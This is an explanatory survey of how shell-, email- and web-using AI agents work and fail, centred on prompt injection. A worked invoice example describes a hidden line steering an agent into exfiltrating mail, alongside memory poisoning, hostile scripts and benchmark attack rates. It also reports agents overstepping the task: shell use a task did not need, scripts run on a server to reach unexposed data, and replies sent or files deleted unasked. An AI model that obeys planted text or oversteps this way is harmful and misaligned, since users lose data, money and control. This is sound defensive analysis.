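# Safety and reliability risks of AI agents that use a shell, email, documents and the live web

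## What a terminal agent is and what it can reach

A terminal agent is a language model that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. The user describes a task in ordinary words, and the model responds with a command for the shell, the program people use to operate a computer by typing instead of clicking. A second program runs the command and returns the output, which the model uses to write its next command. Software developers were the first to use these agents, to fix and test code. By 2026, many people had also given them access to email, documents and a web browser, and were using them for office work under their own accounts.

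The best-known products differ mainly in how users access them. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex began as programming tools and usually run in a terminal window. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that the developer Peter Steinberger started, takes requests through chat services such as WhatsApp and Telegram and can keep working while its user is away. Claude Cowork and Hermes Agent are products of the same kind.

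### The agent loop

The program around the model is the harness. It assembles the model's input, runs the commands the model proposes and returns the results. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, lays out the cycle for Codex, and the other products follow it with small differences:

1. The harness builds the input: general instructions from the developer, descriptions of the available tools, a note on permissions and the current folder, any standing instructions the user keeps in a file, and finally the request itself.
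2. The model returns either a finished answer or a tool call, which is one action for the harness to execute, such as a shell command, a page fetch or a sent email.
3. The harness executes the tool call.
4. The harness adds the output to the input and sends the whole, now longer, text back to the model.

The cycle repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call. In an example from Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a user asks the model to fix failing software tests. The model runs the tests, which produce three failures, then reads two files, edits one, runs the tests again and reports success. A bigger job can take dozens of calls, and Anthropic's software has no upper limit unless the user sets one.

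The model only produces text, and the harness turns some of that text into actions on the computer. By the time the user reads that the job is done, the agent has already changed the files and sent the messages.

Each round makes the input longer, and the model can process only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls for a single request and fill the window. To prevent this, the harness usually replaces the older part of the session with a summary, which is called compaction. *OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness for long everyday tasks that compacts the history once it fills 90 per cent of the available space, but keeps the original request and the latest rounds in full.

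Summarizing a conversation loses details. Zheng and colleagues describe an agent that researches a subject on the web, then edits a file, by which point it has lost a formatting requirement given at the start of the job. Anthropic warns in its Claude Code glossary that instructions given only in conversation may not survive compaction, whereas the harness rereads the project's main instruction file from disk. Losing a formatting rule does little harm, but an instruction such as "Don't send anything until I've looked at it", typed halfway through a session, could be lost in the same way.

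### Prompts, gates and sandboxes

An action the model proposes can be checked before it runs. A permission prompt is a request for the user to approve the action. If the user refuses, the harness returns the refusal to the model as the result of the call, and according to Anthropic the model then typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. A policy gate is a check outside the model that allows or blocks each proposed tool call, or refers it to a human. A sandbox works at a lower level, using the operating system or a virtual machine to limit which files, network addresses or processes a command can reach, whatever the model proposed.

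The products set these checks very differently. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, terminal sessions in recent versions of Claude Code start in "auto" mode, where a separate classifier model reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones. A user who wants to approve each file edit and shell command must switch to manual mode. Codex runs its own shell tool in a sandbox. Bolin points out that the sandbox does not cover tools a user adds through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting outside services to a model, so those tools must enforce their own limits.

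OpenClaw's *Trust model* says that commands run on the owner's machine without approval by default, and defends this as "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself". Sandboxing is also off until the owner configures it. The reasoning is that the assistant serves one trusted person, but the agent also reads text from people who may not be trusted, as the invoice example below shows.

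### Why builders choose a shell

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) argues against giving the model a short list of narrow tools instead of a terminal, as a cautious designer might. One such tool might create a support ticket, and another might look up an order. According to the paper, business platforms already offer an API, an interface through which programs can query and change almost anything a user can, and a list of tools built on top of it only cuts the model off from operations nobody thought to include.

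They tested this on 729 tasks across three platforms: ServiceNow (their employer's product), GitLab and ERPNext. They ran the same model with a tool catalogue, a web browser or a terminal. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the catalogue agent completed 32.9 per cent of the tasks, the browser agent 72.2 per cent and the terminal agent 72.7 per cent. The browser agent cost $3.29 a task and the terminal agent $0.56. Across four leading models, the terminal agent's completion rate was about 35 to 40 percentage points higher than the catalogue agent's.

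Part of that lead comes from gaps in the tool catalogues. The ServiceNow catalogue had 83 tools, but 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks required something those tools could not do. On the tasks that all three agents could attempt, the catalogue agent's success rate rose to 51.6 per cent, still well behind. Bechard and colleagues used the existing catalogues unchanged and accept that a fuller one might narrow the gap further. They also tested an agent that had no shell, only a general tool for sending any request to the API. It completed 73.5 per cent of tasks at 15 cents a task. Most of the benefit, then, comes from unrestricted access to the platform, and the shell is one way of providing it. They still prefer the shell for larger jobs, because it can store large results in files and process many records with one script.

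In their analysis of errors on ServiceNow, Bechard and colleagues found that 97.3 per cent of the terminal agent's tool calls used curl, a standard command for sending web requests. The agent had a whole computer but used it mostly to send requests to one service under one login. They conclude that controls should be applied to the credential. A list of permitted commands achieves little, because allowing curl opens the entire API, and an agent forbidden to use curl writes a short script that does the same. Narrow tools did not fully restrict access either. On 12 tasks, the catalogue agent reached data that no tool exposed by creating a script on the server and running it there.

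Bechard and colleagues say plainly that none of this is a test of safety. They ran no tasks with an attacker. Their scoring checked whether the requested change had happened but not whether the agents had changed anything else, although a separate audit of the agents' requests found that unintended changes were rare. They caution that the results do not show that terminal agents are ready to work unsupervised on live business systems.

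An agent with shell access may also use the shell when its task doesn't require it. In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) gave an agent running on GPT-5.1 a task that needed only reading and writing files, and provided a dedicated tool for each. The agent still used the shell in four of ten runs. Ten runs are too few to estimate a rate reliably, but they illustrate what Goel calls capability–intent mismatch, in which an agent has more power than its purpose requires and sometimes uses it.

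### What an ordinary session exposes

A person at their own computer is already logged in nearly everywhere, and a shell command that an agent runs under their account inherits those logins. Ambient authority is access an agent has merely because it runs under a user's account, whether or not the task needs it. *TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) lists what a desktop typically holds: browser cookies, which let a website recognise someone who has signed in; SSH keys, which give access to other computers; API tokens, which programs use as passwords; personal files; and connections to a company's internal services.

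They also measured how much of this access a task uses. An unrestricted machine offered more than 400 system calls (the requests a program can make of the operating system) and over 100,000 files. On a standard set of desktop tasks, both people and agents used roughly a quarter of the calls and orders of magnitude fewer files than were available. The agents could have done these tasks with a small fraction of the access they had, although file counts are a crude measure of danger because exposing one private key can do more harm than exposing thousands of icons and manuals.

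Email and the web extend an agent's reach beyond the machine, and how far depends on how the user connects them. Anthropic's *Gmail* connector for Claude can read and search messages but cannot create, send or change them. That limit applies only to the connector. Anthropic writes of Claude Code, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too", so a user who has installed a command-line mail program has given the agent that program as well. OpenClaw commonly gets mail this way. In the setup guide from the chip maker Qualcomm (2026), the user installs a command-line tool for Google accounts, and the sign-in covers Gmail, calendar, contacts, documents, stored files and spreadsheets. OpenClaw's *Gmail PubSub* describes a further setup in which incoming mail starts the agent's loop, so a stranger's message can trigger it with nobody at the keyboard. Codex users would add mail through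 an MCP server, which puts it outside the Codex sandbox.

Claude Code has tools that search the web and fetch pages, and Codex has a search tool. OpenClaw controls a browser, which by default is separate from the owner's and has none of their logins. The owner can instead connect the agent to their everyday signed-in Chrome or, on a Mac, copy Chrome's cookies into the separate browser. Anthropic also has a browser agent. Its guide *Use Claude in Chrome safely* recommends a browser profile without access to banking or health accounts and strongly advises against using the agent to manage financial accounts.

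### An inbox full of invoices

A bookkeeper at a small firm might ask an agent to go through the inbox, match each supplier's invoice to the order in a shared folder, check the supplier's website for current contact and payment details, and draft a reply wherever something is missing. People buy these products for routine work like this. To do it, the agent needs access to the following places.

| Place | What the agent must read | What it may be able to change | Who else can write there |
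|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox | Messages and attached invoices | Drafts; with wider rights also sent mail, deletions and forwarding rules | Anyone who knows the address |
| Shared folder | Orders and earlier invoices | Any file, by renaming, overwriting or deleting it | Colleagues, and outsiders whose attachments somebody saved there |
| Supplier's website | Contact and payment details | Whatever a form on the site accepts | The supplier, its web designers, anyone who has broken into the site |
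| Rest of the account | Nothing | Whatever the bookkeeper could change | Varies |

The task requires the agent to write drafts but not send them. Anthropic's connector is read-only, so the agent cannot save drafts through it, though it could leave them in a text file. The Google sign-in in Qualcomm's guide grants much more access than the task needs. People other than the bookkeeper can write in every place the agent must read.

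Three things can go wrong here. One is that the agent causes harm without any attacker involved. It may make a mistake, such as matching an invoice to the wrong order, or it may overreach, which means taking an action beyond what the user authorised. For example, it might send the replies instead of leaving them as drafts, or delete what it takes for duplicates. Some of this can be repaired, because Claude Code saves a copy of a file before editing it. But Anthropic notes that such copies cannot undo actions on remote systems. The user also cannot recall an email that a supplier has read.

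The second risk is data exposure. The agent might quote one supplier's prices in a draft to another, or type an account number into a web form while looking something up. Moving private data to a person or place not authorised to have it is called exfiltration. It can be careless or deliberate, and a leaked login token can do far more harm than a leaked price list.

In the third, prompt injection, an outsider places instructions in content the agent reads, and the agent follows them. The research literature calls this form "indirect" because the attacker never addresses the agent as its user. For example, a fraudulent invoice might include a line telling whatever software processes it to record new bank details for the supplier. This can work because the model receives the bookkeeper's request and the invoice's contents as one stretch of text. According to OpenClaw's *Security* page, an unknown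 sender on most chat channels gets a pairing code by default, and the agent does not process the message. But this filter checks who sent the message, and OpenClaw's developers acknowledge that emails, documents and web pages can carry hostile instructions to the assistant even when only its owner can message it.

Injection often ends in exfiltration or an unauthorised action, but an agent's own mistake can cause similar damage. Telling the two apart, and judging how common each is, takes several kinds of evidence. Analysis of a system's design shows which failures are possible, but not how often they happen. Controlled experiments measure rates, chiefly the attack success rate, which is the share of trials in which the attacker achieved the goal. This should be read alongside the exposure rate, the share of trials in which the agent read the planted content, because an attack that failed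 only because the agent never read the content is not evidence of resistance. Most experiments use a fixed set of attacks; an adaptive attack, which its author revises after seeing how the target or its defence responds, is closer to what a determined opponent would do. Live trials involve real accounts and people, but usually few of them. An incident report can establish that something went wrong outside the laboratory, but does not count the sessions that went well. Usage logs can provide that count, though the people who keep them choose what to publish and may miss harm that nobody noticed. Attacks observed in the wild show what criminals try, or at least what investigators catch. Tests of protective measures show how much a defence stopped, and how much useful work it blocked, under the attacks and tasks the testers chose.

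## Why text an agent reads can become a command it runs

The way language models process text makes prompt injection possible. A model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces output by repeatedly predicting the next token from all the tokens so far. The bookkeeper's request and the invoice are part of the same sequence, and nothing in the model enforces a rule that it may act on the request but only read the invoice.

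In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out that once a model retrieves web pages or emails, a stranger can steer it without access to it. Researchers had previously assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt, usually someone trying to get a chatbot to break its own rules. Greshake and colleagues compared processing retrieved text to running code from an unknown source. In their tests, Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant at the time, followed instructions on a web page that were invisible to human visitors. They also observed that an attacker might only need to state a goal, because a model can work out the steps itself.

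The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases, as he explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). SQL is the language programs use to query a database. If a website pastes whatever a visitor types into a query, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can make the database run it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the program fixes the structure of the query first and supplies the visitor's text separately, so the database treats that text only as a value. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes how operating systems can similarly mark a region of memory as writable or executable but not both, which stops an attacker from writing data there and running it as a program.

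*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains why the database remedy does not work for LLM agents. Natural language has no grammar that separates commands from content, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. For example, "Please send the corrected invoice to the address below" is an ordinary line in a supplier's email, but an agent could also follow it as an instruction.

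Harnesses label which text is the user's request and which is the result of a tool call. Some also put delimiters around outside material and warn the model not to obey instructions in it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these measures as useful but not a hard security boundary. Training can teach a model to take the labels into account, but nothing guarantees that it will.

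A harness can also attach the wrong label. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) traced how OpenClaw passes messages to the model. OpenClaw labelled emails and files as tool results, but it gave messages from anyone in a group chat the same "user" label as the owner's requests, even when the sender had never paired with the assistant.

### What counts as a successful attack

*LivePI*, a set of injection tests for OpenClaw, includes a formal model of the agent. In this model, the agent's context at each step has four parts. The system part holds the developer's rules, and the user part holds the authorised user's task. The agent part records the model's own messages and proposed actions. The environment part holds everything from outside, including tool outputs, emails, web pages and group-chat messages.

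The harness merges these four parts into one sequence of tokens, and the model receives only that sequence, although the notation keeps the parts separate. The model acts as a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each possible input. The action is either a reply or a tool call. Proposed tool calls pass through a policy gate, and the results of those that run are added to the environment part. An attacker who controls a little of the environment part therefore has a chance to influence every later action.

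In Zhao and colleagues' model, an attack succeeds when the injected text affects the run and the attacker's goal is achieved. They write this as Success = A × M, where A is 1 if the text changed the agent's plan, tool calls or final reply, and M is 1 if the attacker got the intended result. If the agent emails the wrong file through its own mistake, A is 0, even if the attacker wanted that file sent. M is 0 if the agent starts to follow the planted text but never finishes, or mentions it only to warn the user.

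M is usually easier to establish than A, because testers can check the sent mail or the transaction records. Establishing A requires a judgement about why the agent acted as it did. Zhao and colleagues had another language model judge the record of each run, and they acknowledge that such a judge can make errors.

### One injection through the invoice example

Suppose someone sends the bookkeeper's firm an invoice that looks routine, with an added line that the mail program does not display. The line presents itself as part of the firm's checking procedure and asks for recent supplier correspondence to go to an outside address. An attack could then run as follows:

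1. The bookkeeper asks the agent to process the new invoices.
2. The model proposes reading the message. The harness fetches the full text, including the undisplayed line, and adds it to the environment part of the context.
3. The model produces its next action from the merged sequence. If it treats the planted line as part of the job, it proposes a search for the correspondence and then a message to the outside address.
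4. The harness executes both calls. The mail service checks the login, which is valid, and sends the message.
5. The agent returns to matching invoices with orders and reports that the work is done.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case involving an inbox of invoices. The main agent has permission only to summarise, but it hands part of the work to a finance agent without passing on the read-only limit. The service that makes the payment can verify the caller's credential, but it cannot detect that a stranger's email prompted the call.

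Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, gives an example in which an attacker plants text in a checklist for new suppliers, inside a comment that human readers do not see. The suppliers' bank details leave the company, but the user sees only a completed checklist. Shaw counts concealment among the attacker's aims because an attack is weaker if the user notices it at once.

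The attack can fail if the model ignores the line or reports it, or if a gate stops the outgoing message. But the attacker doesn't need a password or a mistake by the bookkeeper.

### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: the agent has access to private data, reads text an attacker could have written, and can communicate with the outside. Removing any one of them prevents the theft.

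The task often determines which condition a user can remove. An agent that reviews a stranger's code has to read untrusted text, so UT Austin's lecture slides *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta* recommend keeping secrets out of the agent's reach or switching off its network access. The bookkeeper can only remove the agent's ability to send data out, because the invoices come from outsiders and the orders are private.

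A shell with network access usually gives an agent a way to send information out, because the commands that fetch information from a server can also send information to it. Blocking those commands may also stop the agent from doing its work. The terminal agents that Bechard and colleagues tested on ServiceNow sent web requests in nearly all of their tool calls. Willison calls the possible ways to send information out "almost limitless", but most belong to a few types.

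| Channel | How data can leave | Why it is hard to close |
|---|---|---|
| Email | In a new message, a reply or a forwarded thread | Answering outsiders is often part of the task |
| Web requests | In an upload, a form, a call to an API or the address of a page or image | Research on the web needs the same kind of request |
| Shared folders | In a file saved where somebody else can read it | The agent only appears to save a file |
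| Code repositories | In uploaded code, a comment on a proposed change or a published software package | Publishing code is normal work for a programming agent |

Li (2026), in *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior*, notes that protected data can also leave through an approved, encrypted request to a hosted model. A company whose agent runs on a hosted model has to allow the connection to the model's provider, even if it blocks every other address.

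According to Willison, when researchers report this kind of theft in a product, the vendor usually fixes it by closing the channel the attack used. Users who combine tools from several vendors get no such fix, because no single vendor is responsible for the combination.

The three conditions cover only theft. In another example from UT Austin, hidden text in an email leads an agent to delete its user's files. That attack steals no private data and needs no outside connection once the email has arrived. Restricting the network would protect the bookkeeper's price lists but not the files in the shared folder.

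### Permitted to the account but outside the task

"Confused deputy" is an old computer security term for a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also choose which file received debugging output. When a user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the file, which the user had no right to change.

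*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) reduces the case to four conditions: a requester lacks some privilege, the deputy has it, the requester sends the deputy a request, and the deputy uses the privilege as a result. In the invoice example, the requester is whoever wrote the invoice. *DelegateGuard* (2026) describes injection as the classic problem, "now reached through the very natural-language content the agent was asked to read".

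*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, for cases where a genuine user lacks a permission that the agent has, such as when an employee asks a company's agent for everyone's salaries. Checking the employee's own permissions would catch this request, but the same check would not help the bookkeeper, who is entitled to read and forward every message involved.

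Li calls an agent in this second position a "hijacked authorised agent" and gives an example from research supercomputing. A scientist asks an agent to find out why a job failed in one project. Text planted in the job's log leads the agent to open files from another project the scientist belongs to. The login is genuine, the file permissions allow the access, and the usage records name the right person. None of these controls has any information about the task, so none detects a violation. Li's position paper reports no measurements, but this claim depends on what the controls are built to check, not on how often such attacks succeed.

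Checking each action separately has the same weakness. Surapani and colleagues point out that a policy may allow an agent to read a sensitive file and to send an email, even though doing one after the other can leak the file's contents. A useful check would have to consider the sequence of actions and what the user asked for.

A control that keeps an agent to its task needs a precise description of the task, which users rarely give. "Process the invoices" states a goal but leaves out which folders the agent may open, whom it may write to and when its permission ends. The permissions people grant when they connect an account are also too coarse. They can allow an agent to "read files" but can't limit it to "read this month's orders until the invoices are done". A person or another program therefore has to write the description. If a language model writes it from the conversation, manipulated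 text may lead the model to make it too broad.

### Instructions that outlast the session

Many agents keep notes between sessions, such as the user's preferences or the state of unfinished work, and the harness loads them when a new session starts. If an agent copies a planted instruction into those notes, the instruction reappears in later sessions, where the model may mistake it for the user's own wishes. Greshake and colleagues described this possibility in 2023, along with an email assistant that spreads planted text like a computer worm by forwarding it to other people's assistants.

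Wang, Ba and colleagues (2026) stress in *Security of OpenClaw Agents* that poisoned memory can keep influencing an agent long after its source has disappeared. Deleting the fraudulent invoice would not remove a note that the agent had made from it. A note can also link to an instruction instead of containing it. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a case in which an agent's memory file linked to an outside document, and malicious instructions later appeared in that document. Shared storage poses a similar risk, since text that one person leaves in a folder can stay there until another person's agent reads it.

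Background runs, such as those that incoming mail can start in OpenClaw, make this worse because nobody may be watching when the agent reads a hostile email and saves a note. Zhao and colleagues cite research on OpenClaw that identified this kind of silent change to memory. If the note leads to harm in a later session, an investigator who has only that session's log might see an ordinary request followed by an inexplicable action and conclude that the agent overreached on its own.

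### Whether the problem can be solved

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published the best-known official argument that injection may be permanent, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In it, David C, one of the agency's technical directors, warns security specialists against expecting a remedy like parameterised queries, which work because a database handles commands and values differently. In a language model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". Filters, special training and labels are all attempts to impose a distinction that the technology lacks. He therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks. If the remaining risk is unacceptable for a system, a language model may be the wrong tool for it. *SoK* (2026), a review of injection attacks, reports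 broad agreement among researchers that the problem can be contained but not, in any practical sense, solved.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn this view into a theorem. They start from a modest requirement: the meaning of untrusted text may affect a model's decisions about tools, refusals and memory, but rewriting the same message in another encoding should not change them.

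Their proof begins with the problem of telling trusted from untrusted text using only the numbers that represent it inside the model. If both kinds are equally common, the lowest achievable error rate is ½(1 − TV), where TV, the total variation distance, ranges from 0 if the two sets of representations are distributed identically to 1 if they never overlap. The error can therefore reach zero only if there is no overlap, but a word such as "send" starts out with the same representation in the user's request and in a stranger's email. Attention, the mechanism that combines information from across the input, then brings untrusted text into the calculation of the model's decisions. Training can't cover every attack, because it uses a finite number of examples and an attacker can encode a message in endlessly many ways. Pant and colleagues conclude that no method working entirely inside such a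 model can guarantee the requirement.

The result rules out a guarantee against attacks, but it doesn't show that attacks will often work. By the time a model chooses an action, the surrounding text has altered the representation of each word, and Pant and colleagues assume that the altered representations of trusted and untrusted text still overlap. They support this assumption by pointing out that known attacks succeed against existing models, which is reasonable evidence but not a proof. The theorem also doesn't cover systems in which something outside the model decides whether a tool call may run, so it doesn't rule out a reliable external check on an unreliable model.

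In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue that even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not be enough. Their example is an email that asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The email contains no hidden command, but the claim of approval may be false. An agent that disregards all such claims will turn down people with genuine approval, and one that accepts them will pay fraudsters. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) similarly observes that hostile data, such as false bank details on an invoice, can corrupt the details of an action even when the agent has followed no outside instruction.

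In their formal argument, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compare a real approval with one invented by an attacker, in a case where the two look identical to the agent. Since the agent has the same evidence in both situations, it must act with the same probability, and any change that helps the honest claimant helps the attacker equally. They acknowledge that this does not prove such pairs will always exist. The agent could tell the two apart if the real approval were digitally signed, or if it could ask the head of department. Their conclusion applies to an agent that has to decide alone on claims it cannot check, so the practical answer is to give it ways to check them, although this makes it slower and less independent.

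Optimists can accept most of this and still argue that a risk need not be zero to be tolerable. Surapani and colleagues want enforcement outside the model, but they also say that training models to rank some instructions above others demonstrably reduces unauthorised proposals. In Shaw's tests, one of 43 fixed attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Terra, a leading commercial model, when it was run without added defences.

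A low average success rate for attacks is less reassuring when the attacker chooses the text. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* warns that if the separation between instructions and data holds only some of the time, an attacker can use automated search to find inputs that break it. An attacker can also keep trying, and if each email had an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of working, a hundred emails would give about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Willison likewise criticises products that advertise catching 95 per cent of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security.

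The other half of the reply is about design, and it is stronger because it does not depend on the model resisting commands in the text it reads. A gate can block mail to an unknown address whatever the model has read. David C favours a simple rule that a model processing someone's text should have only the privileges that person should have. Other designs stop untrusted text from influencing which actions the agent takes.

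These protections make agents less useful. Applied strictly, David C's rule would prevent the bookkeeper's agent from opening the firm's private orders while it handled a supplier's invoice, even though its task is to compare the two. Models with the present kind of architecture seem unable to guarantee that they won't follow commands in the text they read. Firms can limit the damage now, but it is unclear how much ordinary work they would give up to do so.

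How often attacks succeed cannot be determined from an agent's design alone, and it is easy to measure incorrectly. Shaw scored the same 258 recorded attack runs in two ways. Counting a success whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted gave an attack success rate of 21.7 per cent, although the user's own task often needed that tool. Counting only calls that did what the attacker wanted gave 1.2 per cent. In the benchmark Shaw was auditing, 39 of the 43 planted texts never reached the agent but still counted as trials. On the corrected version, one model with a previously reported rate of 62.8 per cent read the planted text in 41 of 43 attacks and never followed it.

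## Experiments with planted instructions in email, documents and web pages

To measure how often prompt injection works, researchers plant an instruction in a simulated workplace, give the agent an ordinary task and check whether it does what the attacker wanted. A fixed set of such tests is called a benchmark. Because every model faces the same attacks, researchers can compare models and repeat each other's tests. But a persistent attacker isn't limited to those attacks and may succeed more often than they do.

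### Five ways into one OpenClaw installation

Zhao and colleagues ran LivePI on a real copy of OpenClaw installed on a virtual machine in spring 2026. The setup included working test accounts for Gmail, WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, a browser, a folder of invented personal files and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small real balance. The attacker had five possible goals: to send out wallet files, forward a summary of the inbox, switch off the firewall, run an unknown program or transfer money.

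For email, local documents and web pages, the experiments presented each goal in ten ways, such as through a false trail of approvals or as the last item on an otherwise normal checklist. This gave 50 cases per channel. Group chats and code repositories added 19 more, for a total of 169, and each of five models ran every case once. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Channel (number of cases) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
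|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat (15) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email (50) | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local documents (50) | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Code repositories (4) | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Web tutorial (50) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| All cases (169) | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

The group-chat row mostly reflects the harness. Under OpenClaw's default settings, anyone in a group could address the agent by mentioning it, and the model received the message under the owner's "user" label. The attacker made the request without any disguise. With little to distinguish the attacker from the owner, all five models unsurprisingly complied every time. Zhao and colleagues call the labelling one of the main causes in their installation. The 15 cases are therefore closer to repeated observations of one fault than to separate tests of a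 model's judgement.

The repository cases also differ from the rest because the model didn't have to follow any written instruction. The harmful code was inside a software package and ran as soon as the agent loaded it. That row has only four cases, so it shows that the attack can work but not how often.

The other three channels test whether a model follows text that the harness has labelled as a tool result. The user's request may have made some of these attacks easier. In the document cases, the user told the agent to complete the items on a to-do list in order, and the planted text was part of that list. In the email cases, the user asked only for replies to recent messages. The request can't be the whole explanation, though, because the user in the web cases also told the agent to follow a tutorial's steps, and four of the five models never followed the instructions planted in it.

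For Claude Opus 4.6, the overall attack success rate depends heavily on the mix of cases. Attacks succeeded in 18 of 169 cases, or 10.7 per cent, and 15 of the 18 were in group chats. Without the group chats, 3 of 154 attacks succeeded, or 1.9 per cent. Averaging the five rows, so that every channel counts equally, gives (100 + 2 + 0 + 50 + 0) ÷ 5, or 30.4 per cent. A single repository case changes that average by five percentage points, and a single email case changes it by 0.4.

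All three figures describe the same runs. The published total gives email more than three times the weight of group chat because Zhao and colleagues used ten phrasings for emails and only one for chat messages. This weighting does not reflect how often people encounter either attack. The first row matters most to someone who has put the agent in an open Slack channel, and is irrelevant to a user whose agent belongs to no group chats. The total also hides differences between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall rate is less than three times that of Opus 4.6, but without the group chats its rate is 22.7 per cent, nearly twelve times that of Opus 4.6.

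### Whether the agent read the attack at all

In LivePI, the user's request usually led the agent straight to the planted text. Office work is less predictable, because an agent may open only ten of the two hundred files in a folder. In *APEX-Harm*, Yang, Bibi and colleagues (2026) separately measured whether the agent reached the planted text. They built 180 attacks around 15 tasks that bankers, consultants and lawyers had designed for an earlier benchmark. Each task came with 115 to 328 files, plus email, chat and a calendar. The attacker was a colleague or collaborator who could save files in shared folders but didn't know which files the agent would open.

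They report an exposure rate alongside the attack success rate. Dividing the success rate by the exposure rate estimates how often an attack works once the agent has read it.

This adjustment matters most when exposure is low. In one group of tests, a background program altered shared files while the agent was working, to steer it towards planted text. These attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna in 13 per cent of runs, somewhat below the average of 17 per cent. But Luna read the planted text in only four of its 30 runs, so there were as many successful attacks as exposures. Gemini 3.8 Flash read the text in 90 per cent of its runs and never followed it. Luna's score for the assigned work was less than half that of most other models, and it may have rarely reached the planted text because it did so little.

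Where an attacker puts the text also affects whether the agent acts on it. In tests by Yang and colleagues, a plausible new file worked better than text added to an existing one, though there were only 20 cases of each kind. Their usual method was to create a short file whose name contained three or four keywords from the task. GPT-5.6 Terra read such files in 85 per cent of runs, and the attack succeeded in 50 per cent. They compared this with a better-informed attacker, who knew the user's full request and had seen which files the agent opened on an earlier run. This attacker added text to one of those files. Terra came across the text in 20 or 45 per cent of runs, depending on its position in the file, and the attack never succeeded.

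The table shows part of the results for all 12 models. The first two columns cover 30 cases in which the attacker planted text in files, emails, chats or calendar entries. The third covers 30 cases in which the attacker had replaced a script (a small program) that the user told the agent to use. The last two columns cover all 180 attacks. The task score is the average share of an expert's marking points that the agent's work met.

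| Model | Read the planted text | Planted text succeeded | Replaced script succeeded | All attacks succeeded | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 97% | 7% | 20% | 8% | 0.790 |
| Sonnet 5 | 83% | 0% | 70% | 20% | 0.767 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 80% | 0% | 90% | 28% | 0.758 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 0% | 80% | 33% | 0.877 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60% | 3% | 100% | 42% | 0.389 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97% | 37% | 90% | 46% | 0.840 |
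| Kimi K3 | 90% | 43% | 73% | 47% | 0.819 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100% | 27% | 80% | 47% | 0.799 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87% | 17% | 100% | 52% | 0.777 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 97% | 67% | 90% | 57% | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 87% | 27% | 100% | 57% | 0.696 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 93% | 50% | 97% | 58% | 0.792 |

Replaced scripts were far more dangerous than planted text. They succeeded in 84 per cent of trials on average when the script could do its harm alone, and in 81 per cent when it first needed information from the task. A general-purpose script that the attacker supplied openly and the user asked the agent to run succeeded in 73 per cent. In these cases the agent is obeying its real user, who doesn't know that the program is hostile, so resisting strangers' instructions doesn't help. The agent has to inspect the program before running it. Models did better when the script was in Python, which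 they could read, than when it was compiled and would have needed decoding. Opus 5 was the exception, because it made more checks when it met an unfamiliar compiled program.

Neither Sonnet 5 nor GPT-6 Astra followed a planted instruction in any of the 120 runs that used one. All 36 successful attacks on Sonnet 5, and all 51 on GPT-6 Astra, came from the 60 runs in which the user had asked for a script. The difference between their overall attack success rates, 20 per cent for Sonnet 5 and 28 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, therefore reflects how the two models treat programs.

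GPT-6 Astra read the planted material in 59 of the 120 runs, and no successes in 59 attempts is still statistically compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 5 per cent. That calculation treats the runs as independent, but they share 15 underlying tasks, so the uncertainty is greater. Yang and colleagues say their attacks are too weak to measure the remaining risk for Sonnet 5.

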